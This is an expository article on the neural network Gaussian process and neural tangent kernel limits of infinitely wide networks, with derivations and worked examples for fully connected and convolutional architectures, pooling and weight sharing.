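# Infinite-width kernels for convolutional, recurrent and graph neural networks, and how well they predict the networks

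## What kernel does an infinitely wide network turn into?

An artificial neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry of the result. These entries are the layer's units, and the number of units is its width. Training changes the weights, usually by gradient descent, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Networks are very hard to analyse, but when the weights start out random and the widths grow without limit, a network approaches something much simpler, called a kernel. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, and a predictor can be computed from it using only linear algebra.

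The infinite-width limit gives two kernels. The neural network Gaussian process kernel (NNGP kernel) describes the network while its weights are still random, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how gradient descent then changes it. Researchers have derived both for convolutional networks, which process images, for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and for graph networks, which process nodes joined by edges. These architectures reuse the same weights in many places, which complicates the algebra. The basic theory is easiest to follow for a fully connected network, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below and no weights are reused.

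Neal (1994) showed that a random network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) tends to a Gaussian process, a kind of random function defined below, as the layer widens. Neal wanted to know which prior over functions a Bayesian prior over weights implies, because the prior over weights has no direct meaning. Neal proved that the limit exists but did not give its covariance, which Williams then calculated for two activation functions in *Computing with infinite networks*. More than twenty years after Neal's result, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to deep networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the second kernel, which describes training.

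### Kernels, Gaussian processes and regression

Take $m$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, written together as $X$, with target values $y$. A kernel $k$ turns them into an $m\times m$ matrix $K$ with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$. Kernel regression predicts, at a new input $x$,

$$\hat f(x) = k(x,X)\,(K+s^2 I)^{-1}\,y ,$$

where $k(x,X)$ is the row of similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $s^2\ge 0$ allows for noise in the targets. The prediction is a weighted sum of similarities. With $s=0$ and an invertible $K$ it passes through every training target exactly. There is no iteration and there are no local minima to get stuck in; the price is an $m\times m$ linear system, and the time to solve it grows as $m^3$.

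The same formula has a probabilistic reading. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so that a mean and a covariance kernel fix it completely. Suppose the unknown function is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance $k$, and that each target equals its value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Bayes' rule then gives a Gaussian distribution for the value at $x$. Its mean is $\hat f(x)$ and its variance is

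$$k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,(K+s^2I)^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

If a random network is a Gaussian process whose covariance we can compute, solving one linear system gives exact Bayesian inference over all of the network's weights. Williams found it somewhat paradoxical that infinite networks might be easier to compute with than finite ones.

### The covariance of a random network

Let the network have $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. Write $z^{(h)}_i(x)$ for the pre-activation of unit $i$ in layer $h$, its value before the activation function $\sigma$ acts on it. In the normalisation that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, used,

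$$z^{(1)}_i(x)=\sum_k W^{(1)}_{ik}x_k,\qquad z^{(h+1)}_i(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{c}{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}W^{(h+1)}_{ij}\,\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(x)\big),$$

and the output $f(x)$ is $z^{(L+1)}(x)$. All weights are independent standard Gaussians. The constant $c$ equals $1/\mathbb E[\sigma(Z)^2]$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$, which keeps the size of the signal steady from layer to layer. For the ReLU activation, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, it is 2.

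The first layer is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so each $z^{(1)}_i$ is exactly a Gaussian process, with covariance $\Sigma^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'$. For the next layer, hold everything below it fixed. Then $z^{(h+1)}_i$ is again a sum of independent Gaussian weights with fixed coefficients, hence jointly Gaussian over any set of inputs, and its covariance is

$$\frac{c}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(x)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_j(x')\big).$$

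This much is true at any width. The trouble at finite width is that the covariance itself is random, since it depends on the weights below, and a Gaussian with a random covariance is no longer Gaussian overall. But the expression is an average over $n$ units. If those units behave as independent copies of one Gaussian process, the law of large numbers drives the average to its expectation as $n$ grows, and the randomness disappears. What remains is the NNGP recursion:

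$$\Sigma^{(h)}(x,x')=c\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)\big],\qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x)&\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x,x')\\ \Sigma^{(h-1)}(x',x)&\Sigma^{(h-1)}(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

Each step depends only on the covariance of the two inputs and the variance of each at the layer below. The NNGP kernel of the whole network is $\Sigma^{(L)}$. Bias terms, if present, add a constant to the covariance at every layer.

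This argument assumes that the units of layer $h$ are already Gaussian, which is true only once the layers below are infinitely wide. Lee, Bahri and colleagues justified the assumption by sending the widths to infinity one layer at a time. In real networks all the layers are wide at once, so the speed at which one layer approaches its limit could in principle disturb the layers above. Matthews and colleagues proved that it does not when the layers widen together, possibly at different rates, as long as the activation function satisfies $|\sigma(u)|\le a+b|u|$ for some constants $a$ and $b$. ReLU and the usual sigmoids satisfy this bound, but an exponential does not. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) later gave a single proof that covers most architectures.

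### From gradient descent to a fixed kernel

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights together, and let training minimise the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_j (f(x_j)-y_j)^2$. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, or gradient flow, moves the weights according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f_t(x_j)-y_j\big)\,\nabla_\theta f_t(x_j).$$

The chain rule turns this into an equation for the output at any input $x$:

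$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Theta_t(x,x_j)\,\big(f_t(x_j)-y_j\big),\qquad \Theta_t(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_\theta f_t(x),\nabla_\theta f_t(x')\big\rangle .$$

Here $\Theta_t$ is the tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar under it when the same small change of weights moves both outputs together, so correcting an error at $x_j$ also changes the output at every input similar to $x_j$. The equation holds for any differentiable model, of any width. In a finite network, $\Theta_t$ is called the empirical NTK. It is random because the initial weights are random, and it changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights.

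Suppose now that it stays equal to some fixed $\Theta$. Write $H$ for the matrix $\Theta(x_i,x_j)$ and $u(t)$ for the vector of training outputs. The equation becomes linear, $du/dt=-H(u-y)$, and its solution is $u(t)-y=e^{-Ht}(u(0)-y)$. The error along each eigenvector of $H$ decays exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. For a new input, integrating the same equation gives

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,H^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Ht}\big)\big(y-u(0)\big).$$

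If $H$ is positive definite, the exponential goes to zero as training continues. If the outputs also start at zero, the prediction of a network with a constant tangent kernel converges to $\Theta(x,X)H^{-1}y$, which is kernel regression with the kernel $\Theta$ and no noise term.

What is the constant kernel? Differentiate the output with respect to the last layer's weights and the inner product at $x$ and $x'$ is the average over units that appeared above, which tends to $\Sigma^{(L)}(x,x')$. For all the earlier weights, the chain rule passes the gradient through the last layer:

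$$\frac{c}{n}\sum_{j,k}W_jW_k\,\sigma'\big(z^{(L)}_j(x)\big)\,\sigma'\big(z^{(L)}_k(x')\big)\,\big\langle\nabla z^{(L)}_j(x),\nabla z^{(L)}_k(x')\big\rangle .$$

The inner product at the end is itself a tangent kernel, that of a network with one layer fewer. By induction it tends to $\Theta^{(L-1)}(x,x')$ when $j=k$ and to zero otherwise. The double sum collapses to a single average, the squared weights average to 1, and the result is the NTK recursion of Jacot and colleagues:

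$$\Theta^{(0)}=\Sigma^{(0)},\qquad \Theta^{(h)}(x,x')=\Sigma^{(h)}(x,x')+\dot\Sigma^{(h)}(x,x')\,\Theta^{(h-1)}(x,x').$$

The derivative covariance $\dot\Sigma^{(h)}$ follows the same formula as $\Sigma^{(h)}$, with $\sigma'$ in place of $\sigma$. The $\Sigma^{(h)}$ term comes from training the last layer, and the product term comes from training all the layers below it. If only the last layer is trained, the product term is zero, the tangent kernel equals the NNGP kernel, and gradient descent gives the Bayesian prediction on average.

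This derivation also takes the layer widths to infinity one at a time. Arora and colleagues proved a bound for ReLU networks of finite width. For inputs of length at most 1, if every hidden layer has width of order $L^6\log(L/\delta)/\epsilon^4$, the empirical NTK at initialisation is within $(L+1)\epsilon$ of $\Theta^{(L)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### An example with two vectors

For ReLU and unit vectors whose cosine is $\rho$, the expectations have closed forms. With $c=2$,

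$$\Sigma^{(1)}=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}+\rho\arcsin\rho}{\pi}+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \dot\Sigma^{(1)}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

These kernels go back to *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (Cho and Saul, 2009), which introduced kernels designed to mimic large multilayer networks. According to Matthews and colleagues, the paper reached the correct recursion by an incorrect argument.

For two unit vectors 60 degrees apart ($\rho=0.5$) and one hidden layer, the covariance is 0.609 and the derivative covariance is 0.667, so the NTK is $0.609+0.667\times0.5=0.942$. For a vector with itself, both covariances are 1 and the NTK is 2. A second hidden layer would raise the covariance between the two vectors from 0.609 to 0.684, which suggests that depth makes distinct inputs more similar under the NNGP kernel.

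Training on just these two vectors gives a matrix $H$ with 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 2.942, for the sum of the two errors, and 1.058, for their difference, so the network fits the sum of the two targets almost three times as fast as their difference.

The two kernels also give different predictions, so Bayesian inference and gradient descent produce different functions when applied to the same infinitely wide network. If one vector has the target $+1$ and the other $-1$, regression with the NTK predicts 0.945 at a third unit vector in the same plane, 60 degrees from the positive vector and 120 degrees from the negative one. Regression with the NNGP kernel predicts 1.279 at the same point.

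### Parameterisation and the kernel regime

The derivation assumed that the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, and counting powers of $n$ shows why it should. In a network with one hidden layer, the output carries a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, so its derivative with respect to any single weight is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Each weight therefore moves by about $1/\sqrt n$ over a fixed training time. One unit's movement changes the output by only about $1/n$, but the changes from all $n$ units add up to a total that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The tangent kernel, however, is an average over units that have each shifted by about $1/\sqrt n$, so it shifts by at most about $1/\sqrt n$.

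The count depends on where the factor $1/\sqrt n$ sits, which is set by the parameterisation, the rule for how initial weights and learning rates scale with width. In the NTK parameterisation, used above, the trainable numbers have variance 1 and the network multiplies them by a constant over $\sqrt n$. In the standard parameterisation, common in practice, there is no multiplier and the initial weights have variance proportional to $1/n$. The two random networks are identical in distribution and share one NNGP kernel, but their gradients differ. Without the multiplier, the tangent kernel grows in proportion to $n$ and diverges, and the largest stable learning rate falls as $1/n$, as Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*. Scaling the learning rates suitably with width removes this difference.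 Jacot and colleagues' experiments used a learning rate of 1.0, which behaved much like 0.01 in a network of width 100 in the standard parameterisation.

Under the NTK parameterisation, the infinite-width kernel does not depend on the relative widths of the layers, although these matter in a finite network. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues restored this dependence by letting every layer grow by a common factor while keeping its original width in the formula for the kernel. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their kernels and the usual ones had very similar test error in 2020, though their fully connected kernels did somewhat better after careful tuning of the widths. Other parameterisations scale the network so that its internal representations keep changing during training even at infinite width, and therefore do not produce a fixed kernel.

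Training in which the tangent kernel hardly moves is the kernel regime, or lazy training. An equivalent description uses the linearised network, the first-order Taylor expansion of a finite network around its initial weights $\theta_0$:

$$f^{\rm lin}(x)=f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This model is linear in its weights, though still nonlinear in $x$, and its tangent kernel is exactly constant. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that for a small enough learning rate the real network stays within order $1/\sqrt n$ of its linearisation throughout training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) traces this near-linear behaviour to the scale of the model's output, so it can also occur without large width. Multiplying the output of almost any model by a large constant, and starting it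 near zero, lets tiny weight changes fit the data, so the gradients barely change.

Convergence proofs can require impractically wide networks. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a proof for networks with one hidden layer, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem guarantees that the network fits the training data exponentially fast, but with the tanh activation its explicit conditions require at least $2.5\times10^{15}$ units for 16 training examples and $10^{16}$ for 32. These widths are sufficient but not claimed to be necessary. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found close agreement with the kernel in experiments at widths of a few thousand, so the theorems are a poor guide to where the kernel regime begins in practice.

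### Four things a kernel might match

The claim that a kernel predicts a network can refer to any of four properties of the network, and people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

The most modest prediction is the distribution of outputs at initialisation. It can be tested by drawing many networks with fresh random weights and comparing their outputs with draws from the Gaussian process. The relevant kernel is the NNGP kernel, and the limit theorems apply directly, although *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) still describes the theory of how fast networks converge as less developed than the theory of whether they do. Bayesian inference uses the same distribution as its prior, so it offers an indirect check. In 2018, Matthews and colleagues ran Bayesian inference on finite deep networks with an asymptotically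 exact sampling method, and the results were close to those of the Gaussian process on five of six datasets. The sampling was slow, which kept both the networks and the datasets small.

Predicting outputs during training is a stricter test, and the relevant kernel is the NTK. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs over time followed the NTK predictions and differed visibly from the NNGP prediction. For a single finite network, the empirical NTK at initialisation predicted training better than the infinite-width formula did, because the empirical kernel drifts during training by an amount closer to $1/n$, whereas its initial distance from the limit is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues also found that the error of the linear approximation grows with the number of training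 examples, so a width sufficient for hundreds of examples may be too small for tens of thousands.

Practitioners care about test error, the average error on new inputs, but it is the weakest evidence that a network matches its kernel, because two predictors with the same test error may be wrong about different inputs. In 2017, Lee, Bahri and colleagues compared fully connected networks with NNGP regression on CIFAR-10 and on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The networks' accuracy approached the kernel's as the networks grew wider, and the best kernel was often more accurate. The theory gave no reason to expect identical functions, since the networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent and NNGP regression is Bayesian inference. But later work found that finite convolutional networks without pooling (averaging over neighbouring positions) were more accurate than their infinite counterparts.

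A network can also be compared with its kernel on internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the hidden layers. The comparison is between the similarity of two inputs' patterns in a hidden layer after training and $\Sigma^{(h)}$, which is fixed before training starts. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lecture notes* that under the NNGP kernel the representations do not depend on the training targets, so the same photographs get the same hidden-layer similarities whether the task is to tell cats from dogs or indoors from outdoors. Under the NTK, Jacot and colleagues noted, each hidden unit's activity changes by an amount that vanishes as width grows, but the collective effect on the output remains. Both kernels therefore exclude, by construction, feature learning, which is a change in representations that does not vanish with width. A trained network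 can still match its kernel's test error after its hidden layers have changed a lot.

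## How does a convolutional network become a kernel?

A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image, applying the same weights to every patch. Its units form channels, with one value per pixel in each channel. A small set of weights, called a filter, connects each input channel to each output channel. In the infinite-width limit, the number of channels goes to infinity while the number of pixels and the filter size stay fixed. Different channels then become independent Gaussian processes, as units do in a fully connected network. Two pixels in the same channel remain dependent because the same filters produced both. Describing the limit therefore requires a covariance for every pair of inputs and every pair of pixels.

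*Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) and *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes* (Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison, 2018) derived this limit at about the same time.

### A covariance for every pair of pixels

Take images whose $d$ pixels lie in a ring, so that the last pixel is next to the first and there are no edges to worry about. (In a real photograph each position has two coordinates, and the network pads the border, usually with zeros. The formulas keep the same form.) Let the filter reach $k$ pixels to either side. The pre-activation of channel $i$ at pixel $p$ is

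$$z^{(1)}_{i,p}(x)=\sum_{j}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}\sqrt{v_\beta}\;W^{(1)}_{ij,\beta}\,x_{j,p+\beta},\qquad z^{(h+1)}_{i,p}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{c}{n}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}\sqrt{v_\beta}\;W^{(h+1)}_{ij,\beta}\,\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_{j,p+\beta}(x)\big).$$

The weights $W$ are again independent standard Gaussians. The numbers $v_\beta$ sum to 1 and divide the variance among the filter positions, usually equally. The weights have no index $p$ because they are shared, meaning that the same filter is applied at every position $p$.

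With the layers below fixed, the pre-activations of layer $h+1$ are jointly Gaussian over all inputs and pixels, as in the fully connected derivation. To find the covariance between pixel $p$ of image $x$ and pixel $p'$ of image $x'$, multiply the two sums together. The product of two weights averages to 1 if they are the same weight and to 0 otherwise, so the only surviving terms have the same input channel and the same offset $\beta$:

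$$\sum_{\beta}v_\beta\left[\frac{c}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_{j,p+\beta}(x)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(h)}_{j,p'+\beta}(x')\big)\right].$$

The average in the bracket again tends to its expectation as $n$ grows. Each layer thus acts on the covariances in two steps. The first is an expectation over the nonlinearity, taken separately for each pair of pixels:

$$K^{(h)}_{p,p'}(x,x')=c\;\mathbb E\big[\sigma(u)\sigma(v)\big],\qquad (u,v)\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma^{(h-1)}_{p,p}(x,x)&\Sigma^{(h-1)}_{p,p'}(x,x')\\ \Sigma^{(h-1)}_{p',p}(x',x)&\Sigma^{(h-1)}_{p',p'}(x',x')\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

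The second is an average along the filter, which moves both pixels together:

$$\Sigma^{(h)}_{p,p'}(x,x')=\sum_{\beta=-k}^{k}v_\beta\,K^{(h)}_{p+\beta,\,p'+\beta}(x,x').$$

The recursion starts from the products of raw pixel values, $K^{(0)}_{p,p'}(x,x')=\sum_j x_{j,p}\,x'_{j,p'}$. As before, $\Sigma^{(h)}$ is the covariance of the pre-activations in layer $h+1$. If an image has only one pixel, the filter average has no effect and the recursion reduces to the fully connected one.

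For ReLU, the closed form from the fully connected case applies to each pair of pixels. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two pixels, and the result is multiplied by the square root of the product of their variances.

Novak and colleagues proved the Gaussian limit as the number of channels in all hidden layers grows at once, for activation functions whose derivative grows at most exponentially. In *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026) gave a shorter proof that also covers general kinds of padding, stride (moving the filter several pixels at a time) and pooling. They also proved the first large deviation principle for convolutional networks, which gives the exponential rate at which a covariance far from the limit becomes improbable as channels are added.

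### Two readouts

After $L$ convolutional layers the network holds $n$ channels of $d$ pixels each and has to turn them into a single number. A flattened readout has a separate weight for every channel at every pixel. These weights are independent, so products of values at different pixels average to zero, and the NNGP kernel is

$$k_{\rm flat}(x,x')=\frac1d\sum_{p}K^{(L)}_{p,p}(x,x').$$

Global average pooling first averages each channel over all pixels and then applies one weight per channel. Here every pair of pixels contributes:

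$$k_{\rm pool}(x,x')=\frac1{d^2}\sum_{p,p'}K^{(L)}_{p,p'}(x,x').$$

The entry $K^{(L)}_{p,p'}$ depends only on two patches of $2kL+1$ pixels, one centred on $p$ in the first image and one centred on $p'$ in the second. The flattened kernel therefore compares each patch with the patch at the same position in the other image. The pooled kernel compares every patch in one image with every patch in the other, so a cat's ear in the top left corner can match one in the bottom right.

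### The convolutional tangent kernel

Arora and colleagues worked out the NTK for convolutional networks. Let $\Theta^{(h)}_{p,p'}(x,x')$ be the inner product of the gradients of $z^{(h+1)}_{i,p}(x)$ and $z^{(h+1)}_{i,p'}(x')$ in the limit. For the first layer it equals $\Sigma^{(0)}$. Each later layer has the same two terms as in the fully connected recursion, one from its own filters and one from all the earlier ones, now averaged along the filter:

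$$\Theta^{(h)}_{p,p'}=\sum_{\beta}v_\beta\left[K^{(h)}+\dot K^{(h)}\,\Theta^{(h-1)}\right]_{p+\beta,\,p'+\beta}.$$

Here $\dot K^{(h)}$ is the expectation for $K^{(h)}$ with $\sigma'$ in place of $\sigma$, and the product is entry by entry. At the last layer, the readout replaces the sum along the filter. The network's NTK is the average of $K^{(L)}+\dot K^{(L)}\Theta^{(L-1)}$ over same-pixel entries if the readout is flattened, and over all $d^2$ entries if it is pooled.

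The derivation needs care where it replaces an average of products with a product of averages. This treats the gradients that flow back from the output as independent of the factors $\sigma'$ that multiply them. Arora and colleagues justified this step rigorously for fully connected ReLU networks, and *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* proves it for convolutional ones. Published versions of the kernel differ slightly. In the flattened case, Arora and colleagues sum over pixels instead of averaging, which rescales the kernel and leaves noiseless regression unchanged. In their pooled network, they do not train the first and last layers, so the recursion starts from $\Theta^{(0)}=0$ and the final $K^{(L)}$ drops out. They chose this because those two layers have far fewer weights than the ones between them and so change relatively more during training, which could alter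 the kernel considerably.

Many practical networks also have residual connections, which add the pre-activations of an earlier layer to those of a later one. Suppose the network adds $z^{(g+1)}$ to $z^{(h+1)}$, where $g<h$. The new layer's filters have mean zero and are independent of everything below, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their covariances add. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues obtained

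$$\Sigma^{(h)}_{p,p'}=\Sigma^{(g)}_{p,p'}+\sum_\beta v_\beta K^{(h)}_{p+\beta,\,p'+\beta}.$$

The tangent kernel changes in the same way, with $\Theta^{(g)}$ added to the right-hand side of its recursion. Each such connection adds variance, so rescaling helps. *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks* (2022) multiplies the convolutional branch of each block by a constant $\alpha$ and normalises the kernel. The kernel after a block is then a weighted average, with weight $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ on the kernel before the block and $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$ on the newly filtered one. When $\alpha$ is small, the kernel changes slowly with depth, even in a very deep network.

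Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested how many channels a network needs to approximate the Gaussian limit. They drew 10,000 random 32-layer residual networks and compared the distribution of their outputs with the limit. The match was good with about 100 channels in the first layers, and the variances and covariances were already close at 30. Residual networks of the time typically started with 64 to 192 channels. The experiment compared outputs only at initialisation and does not apply to training.

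### Four pixels in a ring

A small example shows what the readout does. Let each image have four pixels in a ring and one input channel, and let the network be linear ($\sigma(z)=z$, $c=1$) with a single convolutional layer. The filter has width 3, and each of its positions has variance $1/3$. The image $x$ has the value 1 at pixel 1 and 0 elsewhere, and $x'$ is the same image shifted by one pixel, with its 1 at pixel 2.

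We first compare $x$ with itself. The only non-zero product of raw pixel values is at the pair $(1,1)$, and the filter average spreads it over the pairs $(4,4)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, each with the value $1/3$. These are all same-pixel entries and they sum to 1, so the flattened kernel is $\tfrac14\times 1=\tfrac14$ and the pooled kernel is $\tfrac1{16}\times1=\tfrac1{16}$.

The only non-zero product between $x$ and $x'$ is at the pair $(1,2)$. The filter shifts both positions by the same amount, so it spreads this product over $(4,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. The total is still 1, so the pooled kernel is again $1/16$, but the flattened kernel is 0 because none of these pairs is on the diagonal.

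| Kernel | $x$ with itself | $x$ with its shift $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened readout | 1/4 | 0 |
| Global average pooling | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Suppose we train on $x$ alone, with the target 1. Regression with the flattened kernel then predicts 0 for $x'$, while regression with the pooled kernel predicts 1. Regression with the pooled kernel can never give the two images different labels. In this linear network the NTK is twice the NNGP kernel, so gradient descent from a zero output gives the same predictions.

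The zero arises partly because the network is linear. The ReLU outputs of two uncorrelated Gaussians have a positive expected product, so with ReLU the flattened kernel between $x$ and $x'$ rises to $1/(6\pi)\approx0.053$, compared with 0.25 for $x$ with itself. The prediction at $x'$ becomes 0.21. The pooled kernel is 0.102 for both pairs.

### Weight sharing vanishes without pooling

A locally connected network uses the same patches as a convolutional one but has a separate filter at every pixel. *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) expresses this difference as a single condition on the covariances: two weights in a locally connected layer are correlated only if they also belong to the same output position. Covariances between different pixels are therefore zero in every layer, while same-pixel covariances follow the same formula as in the convolutional network.

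The flattened kernel depends only on same-pixel covariances. In the recursion, $\Sigma^{(h)}_{p,p}$ depends on $K^{(h)}_{p+\beta,p+\beta}$, which depends on same-pixel entries of $\Sigma^{(h-1)}$, and so on down to the input, so entries with $p\neq p'$ are never used. Convolutional and locally connected networks with flattened readouts therefore have exactly the same NNGP kernel, as Novak and colleagues showed. The tangent kernel recursion has the same structure, so their NTKs are also the same. The locally connected network has $d$ times as many filter weights, but in the infinite-width limit both networks produce the same distribution of functions before and after training.

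This is odd, because weight sharing is usually part of the explanation of why convolutional networks work. It makes every hidden layer equivariant, meaning that if the image shifts, the pattern in each channel shifts by the same amount. Locally connected networks lack this property. But equivariance of the hidden layers affects only the covariances between different pixels, and those drop out of the kernel when the readout weights are independent. Adding pooling to a locally connected network gives the flattened kernel again, up to a factor of $d$, because that network has no cross-pixel covariances.

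The equality holds in the kernel limit, but outside it weight sharing can matter a great deal. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) exactly solved a model of online gradient descent in which a convolutional network learns $P$ times faster than a locally connected one when the $P$ input positions are uncorrelated.

This result also depends on the prior over weights, because the derivation used independent weights within each filter. If neighbouring weights were correlated, products with $\beta\neq\beta'$ would not vanish, the same-pixel covariance in one layer would depend on cross-pixel covariances in the layer below, and the two architectures would have different limits. Trained filters do have such correlations, so the independent prior is convenient but describes them poorly. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021)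 reports strong correlations between nearby filter weights in a small network trained on MNIST and in all layers of a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, where they grew stronger in later layers.

### Pooling as an average over shifts

Global average pooling turns equivariance into invariance, so the output does not change when the image shifts. On a ring, the invariance is exact for networks of any width, because shifting the image only reorders the values that the pooling layer averages. With zero padding, it holds except for edge effects.

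The two kernels have a simple relation. Write $T_sx'$ for the image $x'$ shifted by $s$ pixels. Because of weight sharing, the value that the network computes for $x'$ at pixel $p+s$ is the value it computes for a shifted copy of $x'$ at pixel $p$. A cross-pixel covariance between two images is thus a same-pixel covariance between one image and a shifted copy of the other, and

$$k_{\rm pool}(x,x')=\frac1d\sum_{s}k_{\rm flat}(x,T_sx').$$

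In the linear example one of the four shifts aligns the images and contributes $1/4$, the others contribute nothing, and the average is $1/16$.

Averaging a kernel over shifts is closely related to data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images to the training set. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) drew the connection between augmentation and global average pooling. *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) proves that, for infinitely wide networks, augmentation and kernel averaging give the same mean predictions over random initialisations. So a network with a flattened readout trained on every shift of every image makes the same predictions, on average, as a pooled network trained on the original images. The same is true of a locally connected network, by the equality above. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) goes beyond shifts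 and proves that the average over a large ensemble of very wide networks is equivariant whenever they all train with full augmentation, whatever their architecture.

### What each kernel costs

In each layer, the flattened kernel needs $d$ covariances for each pair of images, plus the $d$ variances of each image. The pooled kernel needs all $d^2$ covariances for each pair. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so each pair needs 1,024 covariances per layer with flattening and 1,048,576 with pooling.

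Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noted that the flattened kernel for one pair of images takes about as much computation as running the network once with a single channel per layer, because the filter average is itself a convolution. But there are so many pairs that computing the matrices for their 32-layer residual kernel on MNIST took 3 hours and 40 minutes on two graphics processors in 2018, while solving the linear system took about 43 seconds. They left out the pooling layer that such networks normally have because it would have required the cross-pixel covariances.

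Novak and colleagues considered the exact pooled kernel impractical and estimated it by Monte Carlo. They drew $M$ random finite networks with $n$ channels each and averaged the products of activations:

$$\hat K_{p,p'}(x,x')=\frac{c}{Mn}\sum_{r=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma\big(z^{(L)}_{j,p}(x;\theta_r)\big)\,\sigma\big(z^{(L)}_{j,p'}(x';\theta_r)\big),$$

where $\theta_r$ are the weights of the $r$-th network. For the pooled kernel one can average each channel over pixels before multiplying, so the $d^2$ products never have to be stored. For $m$ images, the memory falls from order $m^2d^2$ to order $m^2+n^2+nd$. The variance of the estimate falls as $1/(Mn)$, so many narrow networks can do the work of a few wide ones. Narrow networks also introduce a bias that more sampling does not remove, since it depends only on $n$. Novak and colleagues had no formula for it but found it small next to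 the variance in their experiments.

A year later Arora and colleagues computed the pooled NTK exactly for all of CIFAR-10, with up to 20 convolutional layers. They used the closed forms for ReLU, which reduce most of the work to entrywise operations that GPUs do quickly, and stored the full $d\times d$ array only for the covariances between the two images of a pair. The computation time still grows as $m^2d^2L$. They also found that kernels estimated from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels classified images clearly less accurately than the exact kernels, even with only two classes.

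### Heavy-tailed weights

The Gaussian limit does not require Gaussian weights. In *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights*, Bassetti and De Palma (2026) proved the limit for independent weights with mean zero and a finite moment of some order above 2, provided that the activation function grows at most linearly. If it grows faster, the weights in lower layers need more finite moments. The theorem covers average and max pooling. The first hidden layer is an exception because it sums over a fixed number of input channels (three for a colour photograph), so the distribution of its values still depends on the shape of the weight distribution. That shape also affects the next layer's kernel. The weights do not have to be fully independent either. *Beyond IID weights* (2023) extends the limit to some sparse and low-rank weight matrices, including in convolutional networks.

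The Gaussian limit does require weights with finite variance, because the central limit theorem relies on no single term dominating a large sum. When the weights have infinite variance, the largest of $n$ terms can be comparable to the whole sum, however large $n$ is. Such sums tend to stable distributions, which have an index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. The Gaussian is the case $\alpha=2$, and every smaller $\alpha$ gives infinite variance. A sum of $n$ such weights grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$, which is faster than $\sqrt n$, so it must be divided by $n^{1/\alpha}$ for the network to have a limit.

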